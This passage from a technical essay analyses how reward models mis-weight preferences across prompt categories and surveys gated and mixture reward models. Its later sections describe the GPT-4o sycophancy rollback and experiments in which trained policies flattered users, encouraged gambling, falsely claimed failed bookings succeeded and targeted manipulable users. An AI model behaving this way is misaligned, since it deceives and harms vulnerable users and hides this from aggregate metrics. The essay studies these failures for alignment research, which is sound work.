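In Community Alignment, the reward model was much worse at predicting unseen choices by participants with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these participants came from a second round of recruitment meant to include more such people. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics, and concluded that the reward model had memorised a trait of this group through the group's prompts and preferences.

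The model also readily predicted raters' choices of longer or more compliant answers, but had to memorise many of their choices of shorter answers or refusals. It could therefore match those exceptions in its training data without learning which kinds of prompt call for them. These findings are associations, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison was left out only five times, but a smaller version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions.

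### One edit and two kinds of prompt

Whether an edit removes a legitimate preference depends on how similarly the reward model represents a feature in different categories. Suppose that making an answer longer moves h by one unit in direction u for explanations and in direction v for factual questions. The resulting score gaps are g₁ = w·u and g₂ = w·v, and s = u·v measures how similar the directions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If a developer removes v, the gap for factual questions becomes zero, and the gap for explanations becomes

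g₁ − s × g₂.

In the earlier calculation, the pooled model scored longer answers 0.53 points higher in both categories. If the directions are identical, the edit reduces both gaps to zero. Agreement with raters rises from 35% to 50% on factual questions but falls from 70% to 50% on explanations, because those raters prefer longer answers and the edited model does not. Overall agreement falls from 63% to 50%. If s = 0, the edit does not change the model's preference for longer explanations.

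An edit can also strengthen a preference in another prompt category. Suppose a model has the correct gaps, +0.85 for explanations and −0.62 for factual questions, but a developer mistakes the second for a bias. With s = 0.8, removing the gap for factual questions raises the gap for explanations to 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.62 = 1.35. The model then predicts that 79% of raters will choose the longer explanation, when only 70% do.

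Something similar may have happened to the AllenAI model. Fein and colleagues used only mathematics problems to remove its penalty on length. On RewardBench 2, the correlation between answer length and score then rose from 0.37 to 0.44. They interpret this as undoing an overcorrection, but the edit could also have added a preference for length on prompts that had no penalty to begin with. The correlation pools all the prompts, so it can't show which explanation is right.

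To test an edit directly, a developer could have raters compare counterfactual pairs in several categories, including some not used to build the edit, and measure the reward model's preferences on the same pairs before and after the edit. If 70% of raters prefer the longer explanation and the model's preference for it disappears after the edit, the edit has removed something raters want. Comparing the directions between categories needs no raters, so a developer could do that first and then collect judgements where s is high. The preference for lists in how-to guides would be a good first case. A developer could build a direction from requests where raters find lists annoying, remove it, and check whether the model still favours numbered steps when someone asks how to change a tyre.

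## Reward models that change their weights with the prompt

If no single edit suits every kind of prompt, a developer could train a separate reward model for each prompt category or build one model whose feature weights depend on the prompt.

### Between one model and many

Training a separate model for each category removes the influence of the other categories, but gives each model less data. In the earlier calculation where raters' tastes differ, the longer answer wins 35% of comparisons on factual questions, so the correct score gap is −0.62. The pooled model's gap is +0.53. A separate model fitted to ten factual questions would be about right on average, but its standard error of 0.66 is larger than the size of the correct gap.

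Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It assumes that the gaps of different categories follow a bell curve around the pooled gap, with a standard deviation τ that the developer chooses or estimates. The result is approximately a weighted average:

estimate = (I × category's own gap + pooled gap / τ²) / (I + 1/τ²)

Here I = n × p × (1 − p) measures the information in n pairs when the longer answer wins a share p of them. With τ = 0.5, the pooled gap has a weight of 1/0.25 = 4. Ten pairs that happen to show the true rate of 35% have a weight of only 2.3, and the estimate is

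(2.3 × (−0.62) + 4 × 0.53) / 6.3 ≈ +0.11.

The model therefore still scores the longer answer higher. A hundred pairs have a weight of about 23 and bring the estimate to −0.45. The estimate changes sign at about 15 pairs.

For a typical category this is a good trade, because it reduces the standard error with ten pairs from 0.66 to about 0.40. Factual questions are atypical under this assumption, since their gap is 2.3 standard deviations from the pooled one. With τ = 1, the same ten pairs would give −0.27, which at least has the right sign. A developer with many categories can estimate τ from how much the gaps vary between categories, but the estimated gap for an unusual category with little data will still be too close to the others.

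Real pools don't come with an agreed list of categories, so researchers have tried letting a network read the prompt and choose the weights.

### Nineteen scores and a gate

ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), is an early example of this design. It keeps the internal representation of an existing 8-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model fixed and adds a layer that predicts 19 ratings of an answer, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The layer was trained on eight datasets in which each answer had ratings for particular attributes.

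A second, small network called the gate reads only the prompt. It produces 19 weights that are never negative and add up to one. The final score is the weighted sum

r(x,y) = Σ g_k(x) × s_k(x,y),

where s_k is the score for attribute k and g_k is the gate's weight on it. The researchers trained the gate on ten datasets of ordinary comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving everything else fixed.

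To see what the gate can do, suppose a patient and a pharmacist each ask about ibuprofen and blood pressure drugs, and only complexity and coherence matter. A technical answer scores 0.9 for complexity and 0.5 for coherence, and a plain answer scores 0.3 and 0.8.

| Prompt | Weight on complexity | Weight on coherence | Technical answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist's question | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
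| Patient's question | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.75 |

The attribute scores are the same in both rows, but the preferred answer changes. With fixed weights halfway between the two rows, the model would score the technical answer 0.64 and the plain one 0.63, whoever was asking.

Because the weights can't be negative, the gate can give complexity zero weight but can't penalise it. It can favour plain answers only by giving more weight to attributes on which they score higher. The same limit would be a serious problem for length, because Wang and colleagues found that most of the attribute scores were highly correlated with verbosity. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, choosing the multiple so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

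For each attribute, the correction uses the same multiple on every kind of prompt. Suppose the helpfulness score rises by 0.5 for each extra point of verbosity on the reference data, so the correction subtracts 0.5 per point. If the score rises by 0.8 per point on requests for explanations and by 0.2 on factual questions, the correction leaves a slope of +0.3 for explanations and −0.3 for factual questions. Raters might want exactly these slopes, but no step in the procedure tests whether they do.

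On RewardBench, ArmoRM did much better overall than the Bradley–Terry model from which it started:

| RewardBench category | Bradley–Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference datasets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Weighted average | 83.6 | 89.0 |

The gains are large, but the comparison doesn't isolate the gate's effect. ArmoRM also had the attribute ratings and the length correction, and either could account for part of the improvement. A comparison with a model that combined the same 19 scores using fixed weights would have been more informative.

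### Whether the names fit the scores

Named scores let a developer see which attribute raised an answer's total, provided that each score measures what its name suggests. An informal audit posted online in 2026 tested whether ArmoRM's scores do. Its most useful test paired answers from HelpSteer2 whose human ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale for one attribute and by at most one point for the others. The verbosity score picked the answer rated more verbose in 95% of 200 pairs, and the complexity score picked the answer rated more complex in 86% of 35 pairs. The helpfulness, correctness and coherence scores picked the higher-rated answer only 65% to 67% of the time.

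The audit also found a rank correlation of 0.94 between the helpfulness and correctness scores. If that is accurate, it makes little difference which of the two the gate weights more heavily, and a developer can infer little from the difference in weights.

This evidence is weak. The audit has not been peer reviewed, some of its samples are small, and several attribute names it uses, such as engagement and depth, don't appear in the list published with ArmoRM. Only the results for the five HelpSteer attributes seem usable. The audit's most striking claim is that the helpfulness score was higher for the losing answer in 57% of pairs from HH-RLHF, but the test mixed pairs judged for helpfulness with pairs judged for harmlessness, and in the harmlessness pairs the more helpful answer often should lose.

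The gate also complicates methods for finding biases inside a reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for this purpose, uses ArmoRM as a stress test because the direction that raises its score varies with the prompt. The library can average the 19 directions as an approximation.

This is partly an advantage for finding category-level disagreements. A developer can use the gate's weights for a prompt to calculate how strongly the score responds to a change along, say, a length direction, then average the result within each category. If the average is the same for explanations and factual questions, the gate has not learned to treat length differently between them, whatever weights it gives to the named attributes. If the averages differ, the developer would still need to check the difference against raters' judgments.

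### A mixture learned from votes

Attribute ratings are expensive, and somebody has to choose the attributes. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, tried to learn the separate scores from comparisons alone. Their model is a mixture of K Bradley–Terry models:

P(a preferred to b | x) = Σ f_k(x) × σ(r_k(x,a) − r_k(x,b)).

Each component k has its own scores r_k, and a router network computes the weights f_k(x) from the prompt. ArmoRM adds up scores, whereas MiCRo adds up probabilities. Suppose two components have equal weight and score gaps of +4 and −1. Averaging the gaps gives 1.5, which predicts that 82% of raters will choose the first answer. Averaging the probabilities, which are 98% and 27%, predicts 63%. A component with an extreme preference can therefore dominate a sum of scores, but it can't contribute more than its weight to the mixture's probability.

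The first of two training stages fits the components and the router together on a large set of comparisons, with a penalty if the router relies on one component. The components are small layers on top of a fixed reward model with 3 billion parameters.

The second stage keeps the components fixed and retrains the router on about 50 comparisons per attribute, whose prompts now include a sentence saying what the user wants. For each comparison, the algorithm multiplies each component's weight by e^(−loss/τ), where τ is a temperature, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If two components start with equal weight and gave the chosen response probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their new weights at τ = 1 are 0.8 and 0.2. The router learns to predict these new weights from the prompt. Shen and colleagues used temperatures of 0.001 and below, which give nearly all the weight to whichever component predicted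 the choice best.

The mixture is motivated by a theorem that a single Bradley–Terry model has an irreducible error when groups of raters have different preferences. But a mixture alone doesn't remove this error. Suppose that half the raters choose the longer answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. A single model and the correct mixture both predict 50%, with a loss of 0.69. Only a model given the rater's group could reduce the loss, to 0.33.

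The first stage can still help because a mixture can fit patterns of votes across several answers that no single set of scores can reproduce, such as those in the vaccine example. The mixture also gives the router components to choose from once the prompt includes more detail about what the user wants.

### Results against a single model

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo on HelpSteer2, which has five attributes, and on RPR, a dataset that attaches a criterion such as clarity or humour to each comparison. These are the average accuracies across attributes:

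| Reward model | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley–Terry model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with the same weights for every prompt | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo after both stages | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| ArmoRM | 71.1% | 84.0% |

The 16-point gain over the single model on RPR is impressive, but part of it comes from training MiCRo's router on prompts that stated the criterion, while the single model learned from the preference labels alone. A single model trained on prompts that included the criterion would be a fairer baseline. It might not do well either, as the SHP experiment suggests, because a small model there failed to use an added instruction about length.

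The gain also depends on the training data. After training on a pool of about 700,000 comparisons from many sources, the single model scored 80.0% on RPR and MiCRo scored 81.1%. Developers ordinarily use data more like this pool, so the smaller gain is probably the better estimate of what they would see.

With RPR training, accuracy fell on some attributes, from 83.8% to 75.3% on storytelling and from 68.1% to 62.9% on creativity. Each test has only 53 to 104 pairs, so a single result can easily be off by ten points. Tripling the router's examples recovered more than half of the loss on storytelling. On RewardBench, the average rose from 87.4% to 88.7%. Chat Hard rose six points and Chat fell two, much like ArmoRM's pattern.

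### What the components correspond to

The mixture formula describes its components as groups of people, but in these experiments they are not groups of raters or categories of prompt. The mixture has to account for disagreement between attributes, because Shen and colleagues turned each attribute rating into a separate comparison. If one answer is more verbose and the other more coherent, the same pair appears twice with opposite winners, and the first-stage prompt doesn't include the attribute that decided the label.

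The RPR components show this clearly. Here are three of the ten:

| | Clarity | Factual accuracy | Linguistic creativity | Humour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 4 | 100% | 96% | 28% | 35% |
| Component 8 | 28% | 31% | 95% | 95% |
| Component 9 | 92% | 87% | 65% | 94% |
| Single model | 47% | 42% | 87% | 88% |

Components 3, 4 and 10 favour sober, precise answers, and six others favour inventive ones. Only component 9 does well on most attributes. The ten components therefore mostly represent two opposing preferences, and the single model learned the more common one, as the pooled model did with long answers. On HelpSteer2, three of the five components do best on helpfulness and correctness, and the other two on complexity and verbosity.

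The votes on one pair can't identify the components, because a 50/50 split could come from one indifferent group or two opposed ones. The components have to be identified from patterns across pairs, which is possible because they score the same features in every pair. For example, if raters who like jargon also tend to like long answers, one component can represent both preferences. But when each rater judges few pairs and the data don't record who judged them, such a pattern could come from the rater, the instructions or the kind of prompt. A developer who wants components to match prompt categories would have to label some prompts by category and compare the router's weights across categories.

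Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of mixture directly to a policy in *Mix- and MoE-DPO*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive reviews of films and books, using a gate that takes the prompt as input. Compared with ordinary direct preference optimisation, the average sentiment score rose from 0.603 to 0.639 for films and from 0.648 to 0.734 for books. Before joint training, the gate distinguished film prompts from book prompts only about 65% of the time. Since the aim was a positive review in both cases, the experiment doesn't test whether a gate can reconcile opposite preferences.

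### Training for the worst category

A different approach keeps a single set of weights but changes what training tries to achieve. Worst-category training minimises the largest loss in any category instead of the average loss:

minimise over r: max over g of L_g(r),

where L_g is the average loss on pairs from category g. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, developed this objective for policies that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their algorithm gives each group a weight, increases the weights of groups with high losses, and updates the policy on the weighted data. The groups can be types of people, but Ramesh and colleagues point out that they can also be tasks or topics.

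Applied to the crude reward model that sees only length, the objective has this effect:

| | Average training | Worst-category training |
|---|---|---|
| Score gap in favour of the longer answer | 0.53 | 0 |
| Loss on explanations | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Loss on factual questions | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Average loss | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The algorithm reaches this point by giving factual questions 57% of the weight instead of 20%. The model no longer scores the wrong answer higher on factual questions, but it now scores long and short explanations equally, even though 70% of raters want the longer one. Because the model has only one shared number to adjust, improving the worst category removes what it had learned about the other. Ramesh and colleagues report large improvements for the worst-off groups on global opinion data, but they warn that the objective may be too conservative and lower average performance.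 They also explore a compromise between the two objectives.

A model that can tell the categories apart needn't make this sacrifice. But a high loss can still mean either that the model is wrong or that raters disagree. Even a perfect model has a loss of 0.65 on factual questions, where raters split 65 to 35, so reducing the loss on explanations below 0.65 doesn't improve the objective. A model could predict that 57% of raters prefer the longer explanation, when 70% do, and score as well as a perfect one. Adding a category where raters split evenly would make this worse, because its loss can never fall below 0.69, and the algorithm would concentrate on it although there is nothing to learn. A developer could avoid this by subtracting the lowest achievable loss in each category, but estimating that loss requires several judgements of the same pairs.

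### Reweighting a pool towards one use

A developer may want a reward model for only one category but have mostly data about others. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, from October 2026, describes how to learn a weight for each training pair. The developer trains a reward model on the weighted pool and measures its loss on a small, trusted target set. The method then differentiates through the training process to calculate how a slight change in each pair's weight would have changed that loss, and adjusts the weights. Repeating this gradually gives more weight to pairs that reduce the loss on the target set.

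In the main test of adapting to a new domain, the pool consisted of human votes from Arena, and the target was 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and code, judged by qualified people or selected for correctness. Without weights, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a loss of 0.663 on new target pairs, only slightly better than the 0.693 from guessing. With learned weights, the loss fell to 0.557. The geometric mean probability given to the correct label rose from about 52% to 57%.

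The weights also improved reward models other than the one that produced them, including models with up to 7 billion parameters. A simple rule that predicts a pair's weight from text embeddings worked on votes that weren't used to fit it. With a fixed number of target pairs, the best result came from adding most of them to the training data and reserving 250 for setting the weights.

When the target was a set of about 3,000 expert-level Arena prompts, the first few adjustments to the weights helped on new pairs, but later ones overfitted the target set. The gains reported for these domains are reductions in loss on the same kind of prompt as the target, so they don't show what happens to preferences in other categories or to a policy.

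A pair can also help on the target for the wrong reason. Return to the crude model, and suppose that the target is factual questions but the pool contains only explanations. If each vote for a shorter explanation gets 4.3 times the weight of a vote for a longer one, the longer answer's weighted share of wins is

0.7 / (0.7 + 4.3 × 0.3) ≈ 0.35,

which is exactly what raters want for factual questions. The model now fits the target without having seen a factual question, because the weights selected votes by their outcome. It would be wrong about explanations.

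Something like this happened with TracIn, one of the simpler selection methods used for comparison. It kept only the 10% of Arena votes that seemed most useful for the science and code target. The shorter answer won in 81% of those votes, compared with 40% in the full pool. The resulting reward model had a loss of 1.74, far worse than guessing. The researchers say they haven't shown that length caused the failure, but a developer who selects or reweights data should check whether the resulting data favours an obvious feature such as length.

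### Whether a gate learns the preference or the proxy

A common objection to prompt-dependent weights is that a gate can learn a category's proxy as easily as its real preference.

We can test this on the earlier case where raters care only about correctness and choose the more correct answer 80% of the time. The longer answer is more correct in 90% of pairs for explanations and 30% for factual questions. Suppose the reward model now has a correctness score as well as length, and that the more correct answer gets the higher score 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to length.

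Without a gate, length is a slightly weaker clue than the correctness score, because the longer answer is the more correct one 78% of the time across the whole pool. When the two conflict, the model follows the correctness score. With a gate, it still does so on factual questions, but on explanations it follows length, because the longer explanation is the more correct one 90% of the time.

| Agreement with raters | Without a gate | With a gate |
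|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 68% | 68% |
| Explanations | 68% | 74% |
| Explanations where the longer answer is less correct | 68% | 20% |

Overall agreement rises from 68% to about 73%, and the gated model is at least as good in both categories. But in the one in ten explanation pairs where the longer answer is less correct, it now picks the wrong answer every time. Those pairs are rare in the test data but would become common once a policy learned to pad its answers.

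A better fit in each category therefore doesn't show that a model has learned what raters want. Gates may still be useful, because the reward has to depend somewhat on the prompt where raters' tastes differ.

We don't know how much real gates rely on proxies. ArmoRM's length correction shows that its developers expected the problem, but they set it on one dataset, so a different bias could remain in each category. The gate reads only the prompt, so a policy can't change the weights by rewording its answer. This modest protection weakens in longer conversations, where the prompt includes the policy's earlier replies.

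The published tests of ArmoRM and MiCRo measure accuracy on existing comparisons, where a model that has learned a good proxy scores as well as one that has learned the real preference. A better test would use counterfactual pairs from each category and measure how often the gated model agrees with raters, compared with the same model with fixed weights.

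## Pooled user approval in trained systems: the GPT-4o update of April 2025 and a simulated-user experiment

Even a careful test of a reward model does not show how a policy trained on its scores will behave. Two cases show how training on users' approval can affect a policy. In one, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days, and in the other, researchers trained language models on ratings from simulated users. Both are indirect evidence about category-level errors, because nobody has published a category-by-category comparison of the reward with raters' judgements for either case.

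### The update and the rollback

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts of the update. OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The withdrawn version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

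OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI initially assessed that this signal and other changes, including to memory, had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. A shorter account from earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback.

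Changing the weights in a sum of scores can change which answer scores highest, as in the example of the patient and the pharmacist. Adding a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could therefore put a flattering answer ahead of an honest one, even if the primary signal still favoured the honest one.

Before the release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, and OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It has since promised to test for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, add a trial phase for volunteers, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. Neither account mentions splitting the results of user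 trials by kind of conversation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, give a somewhat different account, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told them that users in the trial preferred this version and were more likely to return daily. Three said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy, which is a clearer warning than the one OpenAI describes. The reporters also write that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, whereas OpenAI's own explanation is more tentative and involves several changes.

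The thumbs signal may not have been the only cause of the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late March version restored in the rollback was sycophantic too, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same of "the last couple of" updates. If the thumbs signal was first used in April, it can't explain the March version's behaviour, though it may have made an existing tendency worse.

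### Whether the error belonged to one kind of conversation

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have reflected users' preferences accurately. They came from users, and users in the trial liked the resulting model. But the update failed by OpenAI's written principles, its testers' impressions, and the opinions of many users once everyone had the model. The Arena votes against refusals are a similar case, because the reward model had learned voters' preferences and the objection was to the preferences themselves.

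Some evidence suggests that the harm depended on the type of conversation. OpenAI says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Validating someone's anger or impulsive plans is presumably most dangerous in those conversations. But ChatGPT was sycophantic in other conversations too. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. This fits a general shift towards agreement, more harmful in some conversations than in others, at least as well as it fits an error confined to one category.

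Average approval could easily have hidden the update's worst consequences. OpenAI estimated later in 2025 that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such people. If all of them switched from approving to disapproving, overall approval would fall by 0.07 percentage points, and some of them might well have approved of the update, which would make the drop even smaller.

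Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The cases show how serious the stakes are, but they don't measure the effect of the April update, which was available for only a few days.

OpenAI has not said how much weight the thumbs signal had, or whether it trained a separate reward model to predict it. Its accounts also omit the size of the user trial and the results for different kinds of conversation. The most useful missing evidence would be blind comparisons, by instructed raters, of the old and new models' answers to the same requests.

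### What a thumbs-up records

A paid rater typically compares two answers under written instructions and judges every assigned pair. A user sees one answer, decides whether to react, and often has a personal stake in the subject. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data can therefore be misleading even if every user reacts sincerely.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes several such problems at Meta, which trained 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often ignored a clarifying question and clicked thumbs-up on the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs ratings favoured wordy answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common.

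The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down also differed a lot between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the reward model could predict thumbs by recognising the use instead of judging quality. Suppose that 90% of thumbs are positive in romantic role-play and 60% in image generation. In log-odds, these shares are 2.2 and 0.4, so the reward model would score role-play answers 1.8 points higher on average even if the answers in both categories were equally good.

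If the reward model identifies the category from the prompt alone, this difference adds the same amount to the score of every answer to that prompt, so it cancels when the policy's answers are compared with each other. But if the reward model relies partly on the style of the answer, a policy could score higher on other requests by writing in a romantic style. Nie and colleagues give no figures for this effect. They considered the thumbs models too easy to exploit for direct use in reinforcement learning and used them only to help select training examples.

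The selection is stronger when users rarely react. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied the heart reaction that users of Meta's assistant can add to an answer. Only about 0.1% of messages received one, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. A reward model trained on the hearts sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, and filtering the training data for safety hardly helped.

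### Simulated users who can be manipulated

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what training on user approval might do. The researchers mainly used a safety-trained version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters. Other language models played the users and rated the Llama model's answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, then repeated the process with new conversations.

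| Environment | What the user wants | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | A booking, made through a tool that always fails | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Action advice | Help deciding whether to try something risky | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | An opinion on a political subject | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

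At first, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour. In the therapy-talk setting, the researchers then had only a minority of users reward it. The policy's input included notes about each user, which described the manipulable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were manipulable, the policy learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving appropriate advice to nearly everyone else.

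The policy learned to target manipulable users even when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In one test, half the users were manipulable, and the only other difference between the groups was that the manipulable users preferred red to blue. The policy learned to target people who liked red. When both groups started with identical messages, the policy had to tell them apart by their replies and made more mistakes. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with manipulable users and 20% of those with others.

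Here a tiny minority got the behaviour it rewarded, whereas in the earlier calculation the larger category's preference for long answers prevailed on factual questions. The policy could distinguish the minority from other users, so it could respond to each group in the way that group preferred. The choice of training examples may also have helped. As Williams and colleagues describe their algorithm, only 6.25% of conversations become positive examples, so if the manipulable 2% gave the highest ratings, their conversations could make up almost a third of those examples.

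The researchers tried two safeguards during training:

- **Adding safety data.** They mixed in comparisons from HH-RLHF or PKU-SafeRLHF. Even when these made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, though the policy's scores on standard tests improved.
- **Filtering conversations.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it judged harmful before the policy could learn from them. This often helped. In booking assistance it stopped the policy from lying about successful bookings, but the policy learned to discourage people from booking instead, which the filter often missed.

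Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either. When 2% of users were manipulable, the trained policy scored about the same as the starting model, presumably because the test prompts rarely contained the cues that triggered the behaviour.

The set-up favoured manipulation. The booking tool always failed, harmful choices led to good experiences, and no real person took part. The experiment therefore shows that training can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens in practice. The policies also learned directly from the simulated users' ratings, with no reward model fitted to pooled comparisons in between, so by the raters' own standard the reward contained no error to pass on. The experiment still shows that a policy trained on pooled feedback can behave very differently towards different groups, and that an average score can hide this.

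### From a gap in scores to a change in behaviour

The same reward error can have very different effects on a policy in different categories. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the size of the effect for a policy that does best under the usual drift penalty. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers to a prompt that agree with a user's false belief. Training changes this share by

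p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over the others, and Z = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀.

The factor p(1 − p) is small where the starting model rarely agrees, so a modest gap in scores changes little there, as with triple spacing. A reward model could therefore favour agreement equally in arithmetic and in relationship advice, and the policy would still become much more sycophantic about relationships, because p was closer to one half there at the start.

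Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers score lower on average. Suppose half the answers correct the user and always score 1. The other half agree with the user, and 90% of those score 0 while 10% score 4. Agreeing answers average 0.4, so the reward model seems to favour correction. With weak training (β = 5), agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 48%. With stronger training (β = 1), it rises to 70%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers with very high scores. A developer who measures only average scores by category would miss this.

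Shapira and colleagues report that, in their experiments, reward gaps in favour of agreement were common and changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

Meta's character models are a practical example of an error in one category. Nie and colleagues found that the policy often answered Hindi prompts in English, and that the reward model was biased towards English answers to those prompts. They collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and built other training data from the failures. On a difficult test set, answers in the wrong language fell from 75% to 1.5%. Because they changed several things at once, the reward model may not have been the only cause, but it and the policy both favoured English on the same prompts.

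They also found an unwanted behavior that the reward model probably did not cause. To stop the policy from overusing emojis, they removed emojis from the text before the reward model scored it. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Unwanted behavior in a policy is therefore weak evidence of a matching error in the reward model.

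### Testing policies by category

The experiment by Han and colleagues is fairly close to a direct test. They trained three policies with 70 billion parameters that differed only in the weight on the reward model for hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, while the weights on helpfulness and safety stayed the same. Each policy then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

The rate of hearts rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight and 28% with the larger one, while average scores from the helpfulness reward model fell by 4% and 16%. The policies also learned to end conversations. Training messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the share of answers containing the word rose from 0.72% without the hearts signal to 2.8% with the larger weight. Per million answers, the larger weight produced about 280 more hearts and 21,000 more answers with "bye".

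Han and colleagues also split the results by use, and found that hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. These uses resemble the personal conversations that OpenAI later said needed great care. A developer who split results by category but still measured approval could therefore conclude that the riskiest conversations had improved the most.

The split is also less precise than the size of the trial suggests. If one of ten uses had 100,000 prompts per policy and the average rate of hearts, a 28% rise would mean 128 hearts instead of 100, with a margin of error of about 30. The trial also measured the same reaction that the reward model had learned to predict, so it can't show whether careful raters would have preferred the new answers.

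A direct test would compare two reward models that differ in one respect, such as a pooled model and a version corrected for one category. Researchers would measure how often each model disagrees with raters in each category, then train one policy on each model, using the same starting model, prompts and algorithm. The two policies should end up about equally far from the starting model, since otherwise one might look worse only because it was optimized more. Repeating the training with different random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance.

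New raters would then compare the two policies' answers in each category without knowing which policy wrote them. Estimating a win rate near 50% to within ±5 points takes about 385 comparisons per category, so ten categories would need fewer than 4,000, less than a tenth of the number of pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. Malik and colleagues trained a policy on each of several reward models, but measured the results with benchmarks instead of new human judgements.

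*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that studies disagree about how post-training affects sycophancy partly because they count how often a model changes its answer when a user objects. This count depends on both how much the objection moves the model and how confident the model was beforehand. If an objection lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2, a model that starts at 1 will switch and a model that starts at 3 will not, although the objection moved both equally. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to record the models' confidence before and after the objection for each prompt category.

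They should also ask some users again about a week later what they think of the model. The people who tried the April update liked it at first, but OpenAI has published nothing about whether they still liked it after seeing how its advice turned out.
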